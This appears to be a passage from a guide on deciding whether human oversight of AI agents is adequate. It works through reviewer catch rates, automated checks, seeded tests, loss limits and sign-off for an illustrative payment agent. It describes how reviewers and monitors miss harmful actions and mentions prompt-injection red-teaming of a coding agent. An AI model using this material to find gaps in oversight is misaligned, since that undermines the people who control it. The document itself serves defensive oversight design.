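Finally, users chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where an agent can do more damage. Others may have chosen auto mode for long unattended tasks, which would bias the comparison the other way. A trial that assigned modes at random and had people grade a sample of all sessions would avoid most of these problems.

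The comparison is still some evidence that auto mode is no worse than manual approval as people usually do it. It can't show how auto mode compares with careful review by a specialist, which Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Multiplying miss rates

In the example above, adding the check as a second barrier gave a miss rate of 2% (0.10 × 0.20). As with two human reviewers, the rates multiply only if the mistakes are independent.

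The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(check misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the check missed)

The last term is rarely the reviewer's ordinary miss rate, because some actions are hard for everyone to judge. Suppose ten of 100 harmful actions rest on a falsified record that both the check and the reviewer rely on:

| | Harmful actions | Check misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
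| Accurate records | 90 | 3 | 11 | 0.4 |
| Falsified record | 10 | 7 | 9 | 6.3 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 20 | 6.7 |

The check still misses 10% overall and the reviewer 20%, but together they let through between six and seven actions instead of two. Their mistakes can also overlap only slightly more than chance would predict. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, 110 of 1,053 dangerous commands got past both the tester and the check, compared with about 100 if their mistakes had been independent.

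A reviewer who relaxes because a check exists can do more damage than shared blind spots. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone misses 5% of harmful actions. The organisation adds a check that misses 17%, and the reviewer starts to miss half because they assume the software will stop anything dangerous. Together, the reviewer and the check now let through 8.5% of harmful actions (0.17 × 0.50), more than the 5% the reviewer missed alone.

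The evidence that people relax in this way comes from other kinds of work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assessed CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In another, radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when suggestions that supposedly came from an AI were wrong. Both experiments gave people a proposed answer, whereas an automated check can run without the reviewer seeing it, so the effect on reviewers of agents may be smaller.

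Hiding the check's verdict until the reviewer has decided removes one reason to defer to it, but the reviewer will still know the check exists. The organisation should therefore run its seeded tests with the check switched on. It can also collect cases the check has missed and use harmless imitations of them as tests, which measures the last term of the formula directly.

Safeguards work better together when they fail for different reasons. A spending cap doesn't depend on how persuasive an invoice looks, so it complements a reviewer better than a second language model reading the same invoice would. An automated check also stops some legitimate work, as a second reviewer would, but a check that wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions adds little to the legitimate work the reviewer already rejects.

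### When people and AI do worse together

The largest body of evidence on combining people with AI comes from experiments that measured how well each performed alone and together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

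On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27), which is the form an approval takes. The results depended most on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

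In one of the studies, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and people using the AI with 69%. On a second task, classifying pictures of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

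Most of those AI systems were simpler than today's, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer research on generative AI has found a loss again. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers and found that humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The estimate uses only the 171 results for which researchers had also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the authors checked only small samples by hand.

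Some results are more encouraging. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o alone answered 71% of questions correctly, and people working with it did better. They also improved on questions the AI could not solve. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work, although this finding was exploratory.

Feedback may also matter. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only ten had told any participants whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations tended to do better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), but neither figure clearly differed from zero. The gap was wider where the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).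 None of the experiments had deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these gaps. People who review agent actions seldom learn whether an approval was right, and if the action was irreversible, they learn too late to correct it. Seeded tests can supply some of that feedback if reviewers are told soon afterwards how they did.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the person could replace a right answer with a wrong one. With a second barrier, the check and the reviewer must both approve an action, so the reviewer can't undo a correct block. The research is therefore mainly a reason not to let reviewers overrule the check. Where the check catches more than the reviewer does, releasing a blocked action should require new evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier,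 and preferably a second person.

### Automating routine approvals

There are three broad views on what to do about weak reviewers. The first is to let software handle routine approvals and keep people for rare decisions. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant approval requests make users less safe, because users of Codex and Claude Code switch off safeguards or approve commands they don't understand. With their automated check, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often. Anyone can give three requests proper thought, which hardly anyone can do for 720. Software also doesn't tire, and an organisation can test it on thousands of cases in an afternoon.

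People then see only the actions the check flags as suspicious. If it wrongly approves a harmful action, that action is among the 713 that nobody looks at. At a catch rate of about 90%, about one harmful action in ten gets through, which an organisation can tolerate when it can repair the damage. For irreversible actions, it is safer to let the check block requests or pass them to a person, but never approve one on its own. This needn't flood people with requests again, because very few of an agent's actions are irreversible.

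### Designing agents around human attention

Mitchell and colleagues' work on reviewers' skills supports the second view, that the agent should adapt to the person. An organisation can change how fast an agent works, how many decisions it asks for and when it asks much more easily than it can change how long someone can concentrate. For example, an accounts agent could do all its reversible work first, collecting invoices and drafting payments, then present the day's six irreversible steps with the evidence attached at ten in the morning, when the reviewer is rested and has only that job to do.

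The evidence for this is promising but limited. Better screens helped the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but even with the best one they approved almost a quarter of the malicious requests. Questions meant to make reviewers think harder have had mixed results. Redesign also has a drawback. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works by itself. Holding supplier payments until ten o'clock does little harm, but a similar wait would be useless for an agent that has to repair a failing website at night.

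### Withholding the action until oversight works

The third view is that an organisation shouldn't deploy a system whose safety depends on human oversight unless it can show that the oversight works. Green makes the most thorough case for this view in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can correct algorithms, but most research suggests they can't do so reliably. The promise of oversight therefore makes faulty systems look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame to the staff who operate them.

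In one of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The vendors and the police chief blamed the officers, even though the chief had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen to use the software.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to public agencies. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and obtain public approval. If the evidence were insufficient, the agency could not use the algorithm for those decisions.

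His argument is stronger still for irreversible actions. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an emergency stop works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and that a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. If neither is available, the organisation would be learning from harm it can't repair whether its reviewer is any good.

Reviewers may do better at checking facts than Green's evidence suggests, because that evidence comes largely from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Judges can disagree about such predictions indefinitely, but a phone call can usually settle whether a supplier owns a bank account. Green himself says it is an open empirical question whether oversight can be improved, and he lists having people decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion among the promising methods.

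Another reply is that people make mistakes when they do the work without an agent. A clerk who pays invoices by hand will sometimes pay a fraudster, and if an agent and its reviewer do so less often, refusing to use them also causes harm. Green's position allows for this comparison. He opposes both abandoning human oversight and rejecting algorithms altogether, and thinks software should make most decisions that need little discretion if rigorous tests show it to be trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse, which puts him close to the first view for routine actions.

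An organisation needs an agent to oversee before it can show that its oversight works, but it can withhold only the final step while it gathers evidence. For example, the agent can prepare real payments without a credential that could send them. Reviewers judge its requests, with seeded tests mixed in, and a clerk makes the approved payments through the bank's website. The organisation still gets much of the labour saving. The clerk must still check where the money is going, because copying the agent's account number into the bank's form protects the company no better than clicking "approve".

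## Reaching a verdict and keeping it current

Oversight is adequate if evidence shows it keeps the remaining harm within a limit the organisation set beforehand. To reach a verdict, the organisation must turn that limit into a required catch rate, compare that rate with the one its reviewers achieved in tests, and decide what the agent may do. It should set the limit before anyone sees the test results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one the reviewers have already met.

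### From a limit on losses to a required catch rate

Suppose an accounts agent proposes 2,000 irreversible payments a month, of which ten (0.5%) are wrong. Each wrong payment loses the company €40,000, and the company accepts an expected loss of €50,000 a month. These figures and the company's test results further on are illustrative, and a real organisation would need to use its own.

Without a reviewer, the expected loss is 10 × €40,000, or €400,000 a month. The accepted loss covers 1.25 wrong payments, so the reviewer can miss at most 1.25 of the ten:

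required catch rate = 1 − (accepted loss ÷ loss without review) = 1 − (50,000 ÷ 400,000) = 87.5%

To show this with 95% confidence, the reviewer must catch 23 seeded tests in a row. A reviewer who caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, would let through 8.64 wrong payments a month. The expected loss would be about €346,000, almost seven times the limit.

The €50,000 is an average, and some months will cost much more. If wrong payments occur independently, a reviewer who just meets the 87.5% requirement will miss two or more in about 36% of months, and each of those months will cost at least €80,000. A company that could not afford such a month more than once in 20 would need a catch rate above 96%.

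The share of wrong payments is usually the hardest input to estimate. If an audit of one month's 2,000 payments finds 10 wrong, the true monthly average could plausibly be from 5 to 18. At 18, the required catch rate rises to about 93%. Auditing several months narrows the range.

### Whether the reviewers have time

Over 20 working days, 2,000 payments come to 100 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 500 minutes, 20 minutes more than one reviewer's eight-hour day, even without breaks or seeded tests. The company can reject this arrangement before testing anyone.

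Two reviewers would have enough time, but each would make 50 decisions over more than four hours, and Anthropic's testers did much worse after that many prompts. If the company limits each person to 90 minutes a day, or 18 requests, it needs six people on duty to cover 100 payments and three seeded tests. When one is on holiday, the other five can handle only 90 requests, so the company should train seven or eight people.

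### What an automated check changes

Now suppose the company adds an automated check that stops 80% of wrong payments, whatever the reviewer decides. Only two of the ten then depend on the reviewer, and the company can still accept 1.25 misses. The reviewer's required catch rate falls to 1 − (1.25 ÷ 2), or 37.5%.

This target is harder to meet than it looks, because the two remaining payments are not typical of the ten. Software easily spots a duplicate invoice or an amount that differs from the purchase order. It is more likely to miss a fraud in which someone has already changed the supplier's record, and a person reading the same record may miss it too.

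Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the eight easy errors and 30% of the two hard ones, or 78% of all ten. Once the check has removed the easy errors, the same reviewer misses an average of 1.4 of the two hard ones, and the expected loss is €56,000. The company would exceed its limit even though the reviewer's original 78% catch rate was more than twice the new requirement.

If the check runs first, wrong payments also become rarer, about one in 1,000 instead of five, which makes them easier to miss.

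The company should therefore test reviewers on wrong payments that the check has let through. Catching four out of four would be enough to show that reviewers catch 37.5%, but four cases can't represent the different ways a payment can go wrong. With 20 cases, reviewers need to catch at least 12. The company must also show that the check stops 80%. If it establishes each figure with 95% confidence, it can be only about 90% confident that both are true.

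### How safety engineers decide what is tolerable

None of this arithmetic shows that €50,000 is a sensible limit. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a method for making such choices. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, divides risks into three regions:

- Unacceptable risks, which HSE would normally rule out whatever the benefits.
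- Tolerable risks, which people accept for the sake of a benefit, provided someone has assessed them properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them periodically.
- Broadly acceptable risks, which are comparable to those that people regard as trivial in daily life.

For deaths, HSE puts the upper limit of the tolerable region at a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. It describes these figures as guidelines, and a company can't convert them into euros. But the method is still in use, and HSE (2025) has no plans to change its principles.

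Under HSE's approach, a company that is within the limit should still take a cheap precaution if it would reduce the risk further. Suppose 30 suppliers change their bank details each month, and phoning all of them takes five hours and costs €200. If the calls prevent one wrong payment every ten months, they save an average of €4,000 a month. The company should make the calls even if its expected loss is already below €50,000.

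HSE also expects recognised good practice as a minimum, whatever the risk estimate. By the same principle, a favourable estimate would not justify giving an agent permissions it doesn't need.

The stricter limit for the public matters when an agent's mistakes hurt outsiders. A company can risk €50,000 of its own money, but it cannot accept harm on behalf of a patient whose records its agent might delete.

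Safety engineers disagree about how much protection to expect from a person. Layer of protection analysis, a method used in chemical plants, divides the risk by a risk reduction factor for each safeguard. According to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, some practitioners give an operator's response to an alarm a factor of 1, meaning no reduction, while others assume more than 10. A reviewer who catches 87.5% has a factor of 8, and one who catches 13.6% has a factor of about 1.16. Unless its own tests support the factor of 8, the company would be relying on a figure near the optimistic end of the range.

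### Harm the organisation could not survive

An expected loss of €50,000 could also come from a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing €100 million. If losing €100 million would bankrupt the company, expected loss is the wrong measure, because the company can make up for a bad month of payments later but not for a bankruptcy. If it took that chance every month for ten years, it would have about a 6% chance of going bankrupt.

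HSE similarly notes that weighing costs against benefits does not by itself set an upper bound on risk, so it has a separate limit for disasters at major industrial sites. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. At that limit, accidents that each killed exactly 50 people would cause an average of one death a century. By comparison, if 1,000 residents each faced the highest individual risk that HSE tolerates for the public, one would die every ten years on average.

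For ruinous harm, the company should limit the probability instead of the average loss. Suppose the agent proposes one ruinous action a year, and the company accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that it is carried out. The reviewer must then catch 99.9% of such actions, and demonstrating that rate takes 2,995 consecutive catches. At three seeded tests a day, that is about four years of work. Even a reviewer who misses one in 2,000 has a 22% chance of completing the series without a miss.

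Software can go through thousands of tests much faster, but the standard is still difficult to meet. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code with malicious instructions hidden in the material it read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, that result would justify 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 0.4%, four times the limit of 1 in 1,000. The evidence is weaker than that because the testers tried 72 scenarios ten times each, so the attempts were not fully independent. The invented attacks may also not resemble the one that would ruin a particular company.

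The company must therefore remove the action or make it reversible. HSE describes a comparable decision in 1967, when Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was so hard to control that no precaution could be trusted to work.

The payment agent could cause a ruinous loss if one attack affected many payments at once. If payments average €40,000, a fraudster who changed enough supplier records could divert €4 million in a day. A cap outside the agent's control could limit total payments to new or recently changed accounts to €100,000 a day. If nobody noticed the fraud for 20 working days, the loss could still reach €2 million, so a company that couldn't survive that would need a lower cap.

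### Three verdicts

With the required catch rate, the test results and the workload in hand, the organisation can choose one of three verdicts:

- **Adequate:** the safeguards keep harm within the limit for everything the agent may do, even at the busiest times. The evidence must include seeded tests under normal working conditions, a workload count for the busiest day, and proof that a rejected action doesn't run. No ruinous action may depend on a reviewer.
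- **Adequate with limits:** the same kinds of evidence support only a narrower use, such as smaller payments or fewer requests. The organisation must also show that software enforces those limits, for example by attempting a payment above the cap.
- **Inadequate:** the tests or the workload show that harm could exceed the limit, a ruinous action depends on the reviewer, or important evidence is missing. The agent may prepare the action but not carry it out.

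Missing evidence has to count against the agent, because otherwise an organisation could get a better verdict by not testing its reviewers. This rule is strict on new agents, which have no record, but people can carry out the final step while the organisation collects evidence.

In the payment example, one reviewer alone is inadequate because they don't have enough time. Six reviewers and an automated check can be adequate, within limits, if they pass their tests. The limits are necessary because the test results don't cover a higher volume of payments, and because a single attack could ruin the company without the cap.

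GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, relaxed its limits on coding agents in stages, according to IMDA. It first gave the agents only to its own employees, for use on less critical systems, and blocked connections to outside tools through a common protocol. It tested further controls before it began to extend access to other agencies. IMDA doesn't report how often the people supervising these agents caught problems, so the case illustrates how to limit harm but doesn't show that oversight works.

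### Who should sign

The team that gains from the agent should not decide alone, because small changes to its estimates can remove the need for a reviewer. If the accounts department estimates that 0.1% of payments are wrong instead of 0.5%, the required catch rate falls from 87.5% to 37.5%, even without an automated check. At 0.06%, the expected loss is within the limit with no reviewer. The estimate can be too low without anyone being dishonest, because a department that wants to save labour may stop looking for errors too soon.

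Banks have long faced a similar problem in checking their financial models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticise a model, the independence to be objective and the standing to get it changed. It warns about conflicts of interest between those who develop a model and those who validate it. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes agentic AI, so it applies to the payment agent only by analogy.

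Independence doesn't guarantee a good review. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says the regulators have dropped detailed advice on separate reporting lines and pay, and now put more weight on the rigour of the review. An independent person, like any reviewer, may know too little about the work, so the company needs both independence and expertise.

For the payment agent, the head of accounts could propose the verdict, and the finance director could accept the remaining loss, because the company would bear it. Someone from risk management who understands payments should check the inputs and tests and be able to block the agent. The reviewers should be able to record disagreement, since they know best whether five minutes is enough. A small company without a risk department could ask its outside accountant.

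The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may sometimes need to use a model, with limits or closer monitoring, before validating it. That exception is a poor fit for irreversible actions because monitoring can't prevent them.

### A completed assessment form

The form below records the decision on the payment agent. Its workload and queue entries address the overload threat that OWASP describes.

| Item | Entry for the payment agent (illustrative) |
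|---|---|
| Action | Pay suppliers by instant transfer |
| Why it is irreversible | Recovering the money depends on the recipient and their bank |
| Action group | Require approval |
| Legal duties | Not a high-risk use under the AI Act; no automated decisions about individuals under GDPR Article 22 |
| Limit set before testing | Expected loss of €50,000 a month |
| Volume and errors | 2,000 payments a month; an audit found 30 wrong in 6,000 |
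| Loss without safeguards | €400,000 a month |
| Automated check | Must stop 80% of wrong payments; stopped 176 of 200 test cases |
| Reviewers' required catch rate | 37.5% of wrong payments that the check lets through |
| Seeded tests | 20 such cases; 12 catches needed, 14 achieved |
| What reviewers see | Amount, purchase order, account number and recent changes to it, all from the source systems |
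| Power to refuse | Rejected test payments did not run, even when the agent reworded them |
| Workload | 100 payments and three tests a day; six reviewers with at most 18 requests each |
| When the queue is full | No payment runs without approval; the rest wait until the next working day |
| Expected loss with safeguards | Best estimate €14,400 a month; cautious estimate about €41,000 |
| Ruinous harm | A cap of €100,000 a day on new or changed accounts; the company could survive a month of losses at that rate |
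| Weakest evidence | Each reviewer saw only three or four of the 20 cases |
| **Verdict** | **Adequate with limits** |
| Limits enforced by software | The cap, 18 requests per reviewer per day, and no payment unless both the check and a reviewer approve |
| Signatures | Head of accounts, finance director, risk manager |
| Valid until | Six months from signing, or an event that reopens the verdict |

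The best estimate uses the test results as they stand. The check lets through 12% of the ten wrong payments, and the reviewers miss 30% of those, which leaves 0.36 wrong payments a month. The cautious estimate assumes the check stops only 80% and the reviewers catch 49% of the rest, the lowest rate that their 14 catches support with 95% confidence.

The cautious estimate still assumes the agent proposes ten wrong payments a month. If the agent proposed more than about 12, the estimate would exceed the limit. The audit can't rule that out, so the company should keep auditing every month and count wrong payments that were stopped as well as those that went through.

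### What reopens the verdict

A verdict applies only to the arrangement that the organisation tested. These events should reopen it:

| Event | What to do before relying on the old verdict |
|---|---|
| A new model, in the agent or the automated check | Audit a fresh sample of proposals, and repeat the tests of the check and the reviewers |
| New tools or permissions | Rate the new actions and look for harmful combinations with the old ones |
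| Higher volume | Recalculate the required catch rate and the number of reviewers |
| Reviewer turnover | Test the new reviewers, and don't count their predecessors' results |
| A missed seeded test | Find out why, and check whether the remaining evidence still supports the required rate |
| An incident or near miss | Suspend similar actions, find the cause, and add the case to the tests |

Higher volume can overturn a verdict even if nobody's performance changes. At 3,000 payments a month, the agent would propose 15 wrong ones, and the check would let through three. The reviewers would have to catch 58% of those. Showing that they can would take 16 catches out of 20, so the 14 they made would no longer be enough. The company would also need nine reviewers on duty instead of six.

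A missed seeded test matters more for some verdicts than for others. The payment team missed six of its 20 hard cases and still met its requirement. But if a reviewer earned a verdict with 23 catches in a row and then missed the next test, the combined record would support a catch rate of only about 82%, below the required 87.5%. The company should then restrict the agent until further tests show whether the reviewer meets the requirement.

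Software changes can make test results out of date within days. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex used versions from July 2026. By the time Anthropic published it in August, OpenAI had released a new version of its automated reviewer, and Anthropic warned that this could change the results. An organisation that uses a vendor's agent should therefore record the version it tested and ask for a contract term requiring notice of model changes. If the vendor won't agree, the organisation can check the version number daily and hold irreversible actions whenever it changes.

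IMDA recommends matching the depth of a review to the size of the change. Small improvements to the agent's instructions may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. IMDA also considers changes in the business or the law to be reasons for a review. For instance, if the company starts paying suppliers in an unfamiliar country, its reviewers may no longer recognise an unusual account.

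The effect of a change can be hard to judge in advance. Someone might delete the sentence "ask if the supplier's details have changed" from a payment agent's instructions as a minor edit, and the agent would then submit more incorrect payments for review. Before using the new instructions, the company can run both versions on the same 200 old invoices and compare the payments they propose. If the new version proposes more incorrect payments, the edit needs a full review.
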